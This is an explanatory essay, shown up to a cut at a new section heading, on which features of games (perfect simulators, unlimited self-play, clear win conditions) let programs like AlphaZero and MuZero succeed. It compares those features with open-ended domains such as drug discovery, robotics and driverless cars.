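# Why games suit AI, and whether open-ended domains share the same properties

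## The features of games that learning programs rely on

Researchers have tested artificial intelligence on games since the field began. Alan Turing proposed a design for a chess program in a 1952 paper, and in the same decade the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel built a checkers program that learned partly by playing against itself. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Programs have since beaten leading professionals at Go, poker and StarCraft, a video game in which players build armies and fight over a map. In the textbook *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) credits the breakthroughs in these later games largely to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, making behaviour that leads to higher reward more likely. The reward is a number, such as plus one for a win and minus one for a loss.

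Each victory has revived an argument over how much it shows about AI in general. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory behind the best-known Go programs, told Fast Company (2026) that games are "a microcosm of something important in real life". The computer scientist Pedro Domingos was more skeptical, saying in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), "Games are a very, very unusual thing." Both could be right. How much the victories show depends on which features of games the programs rely on, and on how many of those features open-ended domains share. Open-ended domains are areas such as science, business and politics, where nobody can fully list the possible actions, outcomes, rules or goals in advance.

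### Tic-tac-toe as a learning problem

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to describe completely. The *state* is a full description of the game at one moment, including which squares hold an X, which hold an O, and whose turn it is. The *action space* is the set of available moves, here the empty squares. The rules determine what follows from each action (the square fills, the turn passes) and when the game ends (three in a row, or a full board). The reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, and −1 for a loss, and players receive it only when the game ends. Since one player's +1 is the other's −1, this is a *zero-sum game*.

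A game-playing program needs a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given state. It may also have a *value function*, which estimates how well the game will turn out from that state. Suppose X holds the top-left and top-middle squares, O holds the centre and the bottom-left, and X is to move. Taking the top-right square completes a row and wins, so that move is worth +1 to X. After any of the other four moves, O takes the top-right square and completes a diagonal, so those moves are worth −1. The value of the state is therefore +1, and a good policy puts nearly all its probability on the top-right square.

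That calculation is *search*, which means looking ahead through possible sequences of moves before choosing one. In tic-tac-toe, a computer can search to the end of the game. It starts from the finished games and works backwards, giving each state the highest value among its next states when X is to move and the lowest when O is. There are at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders in which to fill the board, which a computer can go through quickly. The computer also needs no board or opponent, because the rules, written as code, are a *simulator*, software that computes what follows from an action without real-world consequences. This simulator is perfect, meaning that it always matches the real game.

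Dean (2026) argues in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the only technical problem with Go is scale. The rules are exact and the result is a win or a loss, just as in smaller games. But a game lasts around 150 moves with around 250 choices at each, which gives roughly 10^360 lines of play. No computer can work backwards through all of them, so a program has to ignore most moves and judge most positions without playing them out, even in positions it has never encountered. In the Go programs, neural networks provide this *generalisation*, the ability to apply a learned skill to situations unlike those in training.

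### The self-play loop

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. As Dean describes it, DeepMind first trained the program's policy to imitate about 30 million moves by strong players on an online server. On its own, this policy won 11% of its games against Pachi, an open-source Go program without deep learning. DeepMind then improved the policy through *self-play*, in which a program plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. Training made the policy more likely to repeat its choices after a win and less likely after a loss, and its win rate against Pachi rose to 85%. DeepMind also trained a separate value function to predict the winner from a single position. During a match, AlphaGo's search used the human-imitating policy to select moves worth considering and the value function to score the positions they led to.

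*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) introduced the next version, AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves instead of learning from human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended nearly the same method to chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, under the name AlphaZero. Both programs learn in a loop.

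1. The current network plays both sides of a game. Given a position, it produces a probability for every move and an estimate of the result, so one network serves as both policy and value function. Before each move the program searches ahead with the network's help. The search yields its own move probabilities, usually better ones, and the program picks its move from those.
2. The program records the game. For each position it stores the position, the search's move probabilities and, once the game is over, the result from the point of view of the player who was to move.
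3. Training adjusts the network on a sample of these records, so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's and its estimates come closer to the actual results.
4. The new network replaces the old one. In AlphaGo Zero it first had to beat the best earlier network by a margin of 55%. AlphaZero has no such test, and simply keeps updating a single network.
5. The loop repeats, with a slightly stronger player on both sides of the board.

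Step 3 has a compact mathematical form. Training reduces the quantity

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result, v the network's estimate of it, π the search's move probabilities, p the network's move probabilities, and θ the network's adjustable parameters. The first term grows as the estimate of the result gets worse. The second is smallest when p matches π. The third, with a constant c that sets its weight, discourages large parameters, which helps to stop the network from memorising its examples.

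This process keeps improving the network because the search in step 1 plays better than the network that guides it, so the network always has something to learn from. Copying the search improves the network, and a better network improves the search. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated the finished AlphaGo Zero network at 3,055 when it just played its most probable move, and at 5,185 when it used search.

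Search also gives the learner a better move to aim for at every turn, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *Eric Jang*, his interview with a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo. The learner therefore doesn't have to work out which of its hundred-odd moves won the game. The original AlphaGo's self-play stage had only the final result to learn from, so it made every move in a won game more likely, including blunders.

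After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaZero later played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, without losing any.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues stressed that AlphaZero had no knowledge of its games beyond the rules, but it relies heavily on those rules. Its search uses them to compute the position after each imagined move, to detect the end of a game and to score it. The rules also determine the format of the network's output, which has a slot for every move that could ever be legal. The program adds randomness to its play to explore, and the amount depends on the typical number of legal moves. Everything happens inside the computer, so another game takes only computing time. The rules stay the same throughout, so what the network learns early in training still holds at the end.

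Learning programs may be able to do without search during training. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) examines self-play with no tree search in training, where a position's value comes from looking one move ahead. Looking even one move ahead requires knowing what position each move leads to.

### Three lists of what makes a problem suitable

People who built these systems have written down what they think made them possible, and the lists differ more than one might expect.

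Silver, Hubert and colleagues explained why Go in particular suited AlphaGo. Its networks were convolutional, a design from image recognition that looks for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture. Go fits this design because its rules are the same all over the board and depend on which points are adjacent. A rotated or mirrored board is an equivalent position, so one position yields eight training examples. The researchers also mentioned that Go has a simple action space (put a stone on a point) and that games end only in a win or a loss. Modern Descartes' blog post *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) also lists the fit with convolutional networks first among the features special to Go.

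Chess lacks much of this. Pawns move only forwards, a queen can cross the whole board in one move, and many games end in draws. Yet AlphaZero mastered chess without rotated copies of positions and with a draw scored as zero. So most of the features on that list are helpful but not necessary. The list barely mentions the properties that chess and Go share, such as exact rules, a complete list of moves, and a result that a program can compute, presumably because anyone working on board games takes them for granted.

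*Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, the Nobel lecture by Hassabis (2024), gives three criteria for suitable problems that are meant to apply beyond games. The problem should have a massive space of combinations to search, a clear objective function (a measure to optimise against), and either lots of data or an accurate and efficient simulator, or both. Although a huge space makes a problem hard, a small one, such as that of tic-tac-toe, needs no learning. The third criterion allows data to replace practice. Instead of learning by self-play, AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, began its training with about 170,000 structures that experimentalists had determined over decades.

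The shortest list is by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison 2025). Karpathy says that for an AI to practise a task or job of any kind, the environment has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score any attempt. This is close to how companies now train language models on *checkable tasks*, whose results a program can mark right or wrong.

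Hassabis and Karpathy both ask for a result that a machine can score, whereas the Go list includes only the fact that outcomes are limited to a win or a loss. Karpathy's three criteria, resettable, efficient and rewardable, emphasize practice and leave out existing data, so it would be hard to predict AlphaFold's route to success from them. They also leave out accuracy, which Hassabis included. A robot simulator that gets friction wrong can meet all three criteria, yet a policy that does well in it may still fail to screw the cap on a real bottle. Hassabis asked for a clear objective but didn't say where it should come from, which matters little for proteins but a great deal for a government.

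None of the lists covers *hidden information* (facts relevant to a decision that only some players can see), rules that change during play, or participants who disagree about what counts as winning. Early hopes for the technology were similarly selective. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) named protein folding, energy consumption and new materials as the "structured problems" they hoped to reach next, all of which offer something to measure.

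### Games and open-ended domains compared

The table below rates three games and three open-ended domains on the features that the self-play loop depends on, and also on visibility. The ratings for the games are based partly on Quanta Magazine. The ratings for drug discovery, running a company and passing a law are rough judgements, and a specialist could reasonably dispute some of them.

| Domain | Perfect simulator | Unlimited practice | Clear win condition | Limited moves | Fixed rules | Everything visible |
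|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poker | Yes | Yes | Yes: money won | Mostly: few kinds of move, many bet sizes | Yes | No: opponents' cards |
| StarCraft | Yes: the game software | Yes, at a higher computing cost per game | Yes | Partly: finite, but a vast number at each instant | Mostly: software updates alter them | No: unscouted parts of the map |
| Drug discovery | Partly: for some molecular behaviour, not for whole patients | No: experiments and trials take time and money | Partly: early measurements are clear, benefit to patients emerges late | Partly: chemistry constrains the candidates, but there are far too many to list | Mostly: biology stays put, regulation may not | No: much of the biology is unknown |
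| Running a company | No | No: one company, one history | Partly: profit is measurable, but over what period? | No | No | No: rivals' plans |
| Passing a law | No | No | Partly: the vote is clear, the law's merit is open to dispute | No | Partly: legislators can change their own procedure | No: private intentions |

Passing a law partly meets the requirement for a clear win condition. A bill passes or fails, and anyone can count the votes, so in that narrow sense legislation has a clearer result than much of medicine. But few people want a law passed just to win the vote. They usually want the effects they expect the law to have, and the vote doesn't measure those.

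Poker and StarCraft help show which features of games matter because they drop some and keep the rest. Comparing chess with running a company reveals little, since almost all the features disappear at once. Poker hides the opponents' cards but keeps the simulator, the practice and the score, and a program named Libratus outplayed four professionals at it in January 2017. StarCraft adds thousands of moves per game, made at speed. When Quanta Magazine covered it in 2018, no program could beat the top players. Plaat lists StarCraft among the breakthroughs.

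This suggests asking, for every column, whether the feature is necessary or only made things easier, like the symmetry of the Go board, and whether people can build it where it is missing. Dean's history is partly about discarding things that had looked essential: AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games, AlphaZero dropped the restriction to Go, and MuZero, in 2020, learned to plan without receiving the rules.

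Two people end a game of Go by both passing and agreeing which stones are dead. If they disagree, they play on. A program cannot train on a result settled by agreement, so Go programs use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which Jang explained to Dwarkesh Patel were designed to be completely unambiguous. A player's score is the number of their stones on the board plus the empty points that connect only to their own colour. People therefore partly constructed the clear win condition that made Go look so suitable for a computer. The rules also make games longer, because a doomed group of stones counts as alive until somebody captures it. The program must play to the end, where strong human players might have stopped a hundred moves earlier.

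## Perfect simulators and known rules

Once someone has written the rules of Go as code, a program can return to move 40 and try something else, or play thousands of games at once, which no human player can do. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often overlook how much their results depend on these abilities.

### What an exact simulator permits

Actions in a simulator have no real consequences, so a program can run parallel copies of the environment, reset it to any state, and try the same action from the same state several times to see the range of outcomes. Vandergrift and colleagues call these simulator-exclusive actions. Looking ahead in a game relies on resets, because the program tries a move, notes where it leads, then goes back and tries another.

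Sometimes the simulator is the problem researchers want to solve, as when they want the strongest possible Go player. At other times it stands in for deployment, where the system must learn while operating in a single environment that nobody can copy or rewind, such as a water treatment plant. Vandergrift and colleagues describe how the two cases differ.

| | Learning in deployment | Solving a simulator |
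|---|---|---|
| Interaction | One environment | Any number of copies, resets to chosen states, several outcomes from one action |
| Suitable methods | Learning directly from experience; planning with a learned model, like MuZero | The same methods, plus planning with the simulator itself, like AlphaZero, and exploring by resets |
| Measure of success | Average reward during learning; how little experience the program needs | The best policy found at any point; total computing used |

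The last row matters because further training can make a program worse. In one of their experiments, the performance of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, rose and then collapsed over 50 million training steps. Developers of a Go program could save the best version and enter it in the match, but if a program were learning while it ran a water plant, the operators would have to deal with the effects of the collapse.

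The researchers compared training on parallel copies of a game with training on a single copy. They used PQN, a 2025 algorithm whose main attraction is speed, and which can learn from up to 1,024 copies at once. They trained it on a simplified version of the Atari game Asterix, with 128 copies and then with one. With one copy, PQN learned much more slowly. It also played worse on its default settings, and to correct that the researchers had to let it collect 4,096 steps between updates, the same amount of data that 128 copies had supplied. Part of the slowdown occurs because 128 copies produce 128 times as much experience per step. A hospital or a data centre can't be copied to produce experience at that rate.

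Resets helped in a different way in the Mountain Car problem, where a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to build up speed. For the first two million steps, the researchers regularly restarted the car at random points near the goal, then stopped the resets. The resulting policy was better than one trained without resets, even though the car now had to make the whole climb. Random driving rarely reaches the top, so a program without resets has few successes to learn from.

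### One round of tree search

AlphaZero leans on its simulator most heavily during search, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree of imagined positions, adding one per round. For each move *a* from a position *s*, it stores the number of visits so far, N(s, a), the average value of the positions they led to, Q(s, a), and the network's probability for the move, P(s, a). Each round starts at the current position and follows the move with the highest score, where

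score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(total visits from s) / (1 + N(s, a))

The second term is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves that the network rates as probable and that the search has rarely visited. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which c is about 1.25 and grows very slowly as visits accumulate.

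Suppose there are three moves, and values run from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The search has made 16 visits, so the square root is 4.

| Move | Probability P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.35 | 6 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

1. *Selection.* Move C has the highest score, because the search has never tried it.
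2. *Expansion.* The simulator computes the position after C, and the search adds it to the tree. The network then produces move probabilities for this position and an estimate of its value, say 0.70 for the player who chose C.
3. *Backup.* The search updates the statistics of every move on the path. Here the path is one move long, so C now has one visit and an average value of 0.70.

In the next round C scores 1.09, and the search moves on to the opponent's replies. If the network had given the position a value of 0.20, C would have scored 0.59 and the search would have returned to A. AlphaZero runs 800 such rounds per move, then picks its move based on the visit counts.

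All of this depends on the simulator computing the correct position in step 2. If it doesn't, the network evaluates a situation that cannot arise, and the backup mixes that value into the averages for every move leading there.

### How small errors grow

Suppose a model predicts the next state correctly 99% of the time, and after one wrong prediction, every later one is wrong too. The chance that it is still right after 50 steps is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. After 150 steps, roughly the length of a game of Go, the chance is 22%. With 99.9% accuracy per step, the figures are 95% and 86%.

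The *simulation lemma*, a result due to the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, puts a limit on the damage. Let each reward lie between 0 and R, and let a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, reduce the weight of each later reward, so that the program in effect looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Suppose the model gets rewards right, and that for every state and action its probability for any set of next states is off by at most ε. Then, for every policy π and state s,

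|V̂(s) − V(s)| ≤ γεR / (1 − γ)²

where V is the policy's true value and V̂ its value according to the model. In words, the error is at most the one-step error times the largest reward times roughly the square of the planning horizon. The horizon counts twice because the model can go wrong at any step, and each mistake can spoil all the reward that follows.

With a horizon of 50 steps (γ = 0.98) and a one-step error of 1%, the limit is 24.5R, and the most any policy could earn is 50R. A program that picks the policy with the highest value in the model can fall short of the best policy by up to twice the limit, or 49R, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Cutting the one-step error to 0.1% reduces the possible shortfall to 4.9R.

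This is a worst case, and many errors do no harm, such as a driving model getting the colour of a shopfront wrong. However, the lemma assumes a small error in *every* state, including states that nobody has data on. Jeen (2024) points out in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that learned simulators are only approximately correct and can be wildly wrong outside their training data.

Search makes errors in a model more harmful, because it tends to select plans that the model overrates. If a model of a racing track is missing a wall, a planner looking for the fastest route will probably go through the gap. Random errors have a similar effect. Suppose 100 plans are all worth 0.5, and the model's estimates are off by a random amount, typically about 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.75. With 10,000 plans it will be nearly 0.9, although the plan selected is still worth only 0.5.

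### MuZero's learned rules

In 2018 the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio told Quanta Magazine that there was "a huge difference" between a perfect model of an environment and one estimated from data. The following year, DeepMind's MuZero showed that a model learned from data can work as well as a perfect one in board games.

MuZero replaces AlphaZero's simulator with a *world model*, a simulator learned from data. One network turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A second network predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward from a hidden state and an imagined move. A third produces move probabilities and a value from any hidden state. The tree search works as before, except that step 2 uses the second network instead of the rules.

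Training runs MuZero's networks on short stretches of recorded play, five moves ahead, and adjusts them only to predict rewards, search probabilities and values more accurately. The hidden state therefore doesn't have to look like a board, and it can omit anything irrelevant to those predictions. This avoids much of the trouble with earlier world models, which tried to predict every pixel. MuZero uses the real list of legal moves only for the current position. Inside the search, the network soon learns to give moves that never occur a negligible probability.

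MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested whether errors build up when the search runs longer. In Go, MuZero kept pace with a program searching with the true rules even at 10 seconds per move, compared with about 0.1 seconds in training. MuZero also beat the previous best method in 42 of 57 Atari games, but the gains from search there were small. They levelled off at around 100 rounds of search and then declined slightly, which the researchers attributed to a less accurate model.

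So a program can plan without being given the rules, but MuZero still practised in the real game. It made moves, and the game software returned the true next position and result. For Atari, this practice took 20 billion frames per game, more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A version that reused old recordings needed 200 million frames, a little over a month of play, but scored much lower.

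Training on the results of its own play probably explains why the mistakes in MuZero's model didn't ruin the search. When a false prediction makes a bad move look good, MuZero plays the move, gets a poor result and trains on it, so the search exposes the errors that most need correcting. Learning from bad moves this way does little harm in Atari, but in a chemical plant each one could cause an accident. MuZero's experiments also involved no hidden information, and its model predicts a single next state for each move, with no allowance for chance.

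### Simulators written by a language model

A language model can produce a simulator with far less practice when the rules are written down. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a text description of each of ten games, along with recordings of five random playthroughs. Gemini wrote a Python program that computes the next state, lists the legal moves, and determines rewards and when the game ends. The researchers turned every recorded move into an automatic test and sent failures back to Gemini for repair until the program passed all the tests or Gemini had made 500 attempts. Tree search then used the finished program to choose moves, running 1,000 rounds for each one.

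Players could see the full state of play in five of the ten games, and the other five hid some information. Four of the ten were newly invented, so Gemini couldn't have seen their code in training. The opponents were Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly and a tree search that used the game's true code. For the fully visible games, the table gives wins per 100 matches, moving first and then second.

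| Game | Wins against Gemini | Of those, wins by forfeit | Wins against search with the true rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 / 0, the rest draws | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0, all draws |
| Connect Four | 100 / 100 | 2 / 1 | 69 / 28 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe (new) | 89 / 93 | 0 / 0 | 88 / 37 |
| Backgammon | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 8 / 7 |
| Generalised chess (new) | 100 / 100 | 92 / 97 | 18 / 49 |

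Lehrach and colleagues report that their method beat or matched Gemini in nine of the ten games, all except a new card game, Hand of War. But many of the wins were forfeits, because players received no list of legal moves and lost if they attempted an illegal one. In backgammon and generalised chess, the results mostly show that Gemini couldn't keep track of the rules while playing, even though it could write them correctly as code. That is still a good argument for having a simulator. Connect Four and generalised tic-tac-toe are better evidence about strategy, because forfeits there were rare or absent.

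The researchers also describe their program and the search with the true rules as similarly strong, but the program lost more than 90% of its backgammon games. It predicted 99.9% of test moves correctly, so errors in the rules aren't an obvious explanation for the losses.

The method failed on gin rummy, which has a long scoring procedure. After 500 attempts, the code still got about a quarter of the test moves wrong, and it forfeited 94% of its games against the search that used the true rules. It beat Gemini only because Gemini forfeited nearly every game.

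The researchers also trained policies by reinforcement learning entirely inside the written simulators. The Connect Four policy won 92% of its games against Gemini when it moved first, and 2% when it moved second. It had trained only against random opponents, so an accurate simulator was not enough to make it reliable.

These games all had written rules, so the experiment tested turning known rules into code more than discovering unknown ones. The method might suit a tax code, which also has written rules. But nobody has a rulebook for a cell or a market, and five recordings of random behaviour would reveal little about either.

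### World models learned from recordings

When the rules aren't known, a program can learn a world model from recordings. Dreamer, another DeepMind program, does most of its learning inside such a model. It learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes a long sequence of preparatory steps. Its *Nature* paper appeared in 2025, and one of its developers suggested that the ability could help robots learn in the real world. But as Vandergrift and colleagues note, Dreamer gathered its experience from 64 copies of Minecraft at once, which a robot could not do in a real kitchen.

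Dreamer 4, from September 2025, removed that dependence. It learned a model of Minecraft from recorded human play and practised only inside the model, and it sometimes obtained diamonds without having played the real game during training. That is closer to the situation of a hospital or factory, which has records but can't experiment freely. Unlike MuZero, however, Dreamer 4 couldn't use play in the real game to correct its model during training.

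DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, turns a text description into a world that a user can walk around in and that stays consistent for a few minutes. A world that looks realistic may still simulate friction or weight inaccurately, so its appearance is weak evidence that a policy trained in it will work outside it.

People disagree about how accurate these models can become. Jeen contrasts the "big world hypothesis", that the world will always be too large and complex to model accurately, with the "platonic representation hypothesis", that large networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The dispute matters a great deal when nobody knows in advance which details will affect the result, but judging by MuZero, it matters less when a program needs to predict only a few quantities.

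### Robots and driverless cars

Robotics researchers have long worked with imperfect simulators, and their standard remedy is *domain randomisation*. They train the policy in thousands of simulations with different friction, weights, lighting and delays, instead of trying to find the exact friction of a robot's fingertips. A policy that works in all of them has a fair chance of working on the real robot, provided that real conditions fall within the simulated range. In 2019 OpenAI used this approach to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, with all the training done in simulation. The real hand completed the cube about 60% of the time, or 20% for the hardest scrambles.

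Randomisation covers only what engineers think to vary. They can vary friction within a range, but if the simulator has no loose cables, the policy never practises with them. Driving has the same problem on a larger scale. Quanta Magazine gave the example of a bird flying straight at a car's camera.

Waymo, Google's sister company, tests its driving software over billions of simulated miles. In February 2026 it presented a simulator, based on Genie 3, that generates camera and laser-sensor data for scenes its cars have hardly ever recorded, such as a tornado. Waymo can also check its simulations against a great deal of real driving.

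Waymo's safety record suggests that a simulator doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Waymo calculates that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering roughly 50 million miles, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*). Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*).

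These figures don't measure how much simulation contributed. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so old miles may be weak evidence about the current system. Waymo's cars also get human help that a Go program does not. Reimer pointed out that remote staff step in when a car gets into difficulty.

Waymo's cars have persistently struggled with freeway roadworks. By June 2026, they had entered closed construction zones more than a dozen times (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). Waymo paused its freeway service, recalled the cars and updated their software. Freeway rides began to return in late July. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to pass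 highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions.

The incidents don't prove that Waymo's simulator was at fault, because a car can enter a closure either by failing to detect the cones or by misjudging what they mean. Still, roadworks are much more common than tornadoes, and Waymo had known about this weakness since at least May. It could presumably simulate as many closures as it liked, yet the software update didn't prevent another failure. At the end of November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Besides entering closed freeway lanes, the cars had failed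 to stay stopped when police officers directed them by hand.

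## Unlimited practice games and slow, costly experiments

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, or about 1,400 a second. A drug company may wait more than a year for the result of a single trial. Experiments in open-ended domains are mostly slow too, though less uniformly than sceptics sometimes suggest.

### Training totals

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured their board-game program's practice in games, as did Silver, Hubert and colleagues. Developers of video-game programs often measure practice in years of play instead. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that was rated above 99.8% of ranked human StarCraft players. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base,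 and OpenAI (2019) put the program's experience at 45,000 years.

| Program | Practice | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 4.9 million games | 3 days |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million games | 40 days |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games | 9 hours |
| AlphaStar, early version | Up to 200 years of play per agent | 14 days |
| AlphaStar, final version | 16,000 simultaneous matches for each of 12 agents | 44 days |
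| OpenAI Five | About 45,000 years of play | 10 months |

The 200-year figure, from DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), belongs to the early version only, although people often quote it for the final one.

Developers reach such totals by making games short and running many at once. AlphaZero spent 40 milliseconds on each training move, so a game took about four seconds, and 5,000 chips played simultaneously. A single chip would have needed about five years to play the same games. Dota 2 games last around 45 minutes, so OpenAI relied more on running them in parallel. It ran the games at half speed because the same machines could then run slightly more than twice as many at once (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

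The Register (2019) estimated that the specialised chips for AlphaStar's 44 days of training would cost about $3.2 million at Google's rental rates. OpenAI conceded that so much experience "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment".

### An opponent that keeps pace

Besides being playable in large numbers, games with an opponent keep giving players new things to learn. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical version of Go for one person, who places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who finds it has nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent with white stones produces the game that people have studied for millennia. Each side's improvements give the other new problems, and Leibo and colleagues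 call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum.

In self-play the opponent is also about as strong as the learner, because it is the learner or a recent copy. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Quanta Magazine that in self-play, "anytime you discover a small thing, your opponent immediately uses it against you". AlphaGo Zero's games got harder as it trained. After three hours, both sides chased captures like human beginners. After 19 hours they were fighting over territory and the survival of groups, and after 70 hours they played balanced games with several battles at once. A beginner that faced the 70-hour player from the start would lose every game, whatever it tried.

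Equal opponents are useful because games against them have the least predictable results. If a program wins with probability x, the variance of the result is x(1 − x), which is largest at x = 0.5 and about 25 times smaller at x = 0.99. At a 99% win rate, the program's estimates already predict a win, so another win hardly changes them.

DeepMind used this formula to train AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues found that picking opponents at random from all earlier players wasted many games, because the agent beat some of them nearly every time. They instead gave each opponent a weight based on x, the agent's win rate against it. The weighting x(1 − x) favours opponents of about equal strength, while (1 − x) raised to some power favours those the agent finds hardest to beat. For three possible opponents and a power of 1, the chances of selection are as follows.

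| Agent's win rate | Chance when favouring equals | Chance when favouring the hardest |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3% | 1% |
| 50% | 71% | 35% |
| 10% | 26% | 64% |

But an equal opponent doesn't guarantee progress. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner can move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its previous version every time. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still lists this cycling as a limitation of self-play. The usual remedy is to keep training against old opponents. OpenAI Five played 20% of its games against earlier versions of itself. In a simplified StarCraft test, agents trained by self-play alone were almost as strong as those trained by DeepMind's mixed method, but they forgot more. Their win rate against their most difficult past version averaged 46%, compared with around 70% for agents trained by the mixed method.

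Self-play can also fail to start. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated bodies to wrestle and to kick balls past a defender. A body that can't stand up will almost never score by accident, so for the first 10–15% of training the researchers also rewarded simple skills such as walking forward. After that, competition was enough for the bodies to learn to tackle, duck and feint.

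Drug-design problems don't automatically get harder to match a chemist's growing skill. Somebody has to choose the next problem, and it may be far too easy or far too hard. Companies do have rivals that respond to them, but those rivals may be much stronger, as when a start-up has to compete with Amazon in its first month.

### Replacing games with experiments

At one trial a day, 44 million trials would take about 120,000 years. A thousand laboratories working in parallel would still need about 120.

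This comparison is somewhat unfair to laboratories, because AlphaZero began with random moves, while chemists and medical researchers begin with training and published research. Laboratories can't run enough experiments to copy AlphaZero's method directly, but the comparison doesn't show how many trials a learner needs if it starts with most of what people already know.

Trials also vary widely in price. Thomas Moore and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University estimated in 2018 that the clinical trials supporting new drug approvals cost a median of $19 million, about six times The Register's figure for AlphaStar's whole training run. The other ranges below are rough.

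| One trial | Time to a result | Price | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play game of chess | Seconds | A cent or less | None |
| Wet-laboratory experiment | Hours to weeks | A few dollars to thousands | Wasted materials, occasionally an accident |
| Product launch | Months to years | Thousands to hundreds of millions of dollars | Losses, damaged reputation, injured customers |
| Late-stage clinical trial | One to several years | Around $19 million | Injury or death of patients |
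| Policy reform | Years to decades | Up to billions of dollars | Harm to many people, hard to reverse |

Some business questions can be tested quickly and cheaply. A large website can show two versions of a page to thousands of visitors and have an answer within days. A company can use this method to choose the wording of a button, but not to decide whether to enter the Indian market.

A current drug trial shows how long the delay can be. On September 9, 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received rentosertib in a phase 3 trial, the large test that usually precedes approval. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which progressively scars the lungs. Insilico used AI to find both the protein it blocks and the molecule itself. According to Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026), the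 trial will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

Insilico Medicine (2026) reported in July that, in an earlier trial, patients on the highest daily dose had gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks. That group contained only 18 people, so chance could account for part of the gain. A chess program's developers could resolve a similar doubt in less than a second by having it play another thousand games, whereas Insilico has to recruit hundreds of patients and wait a year.

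### Kind and wicked environments

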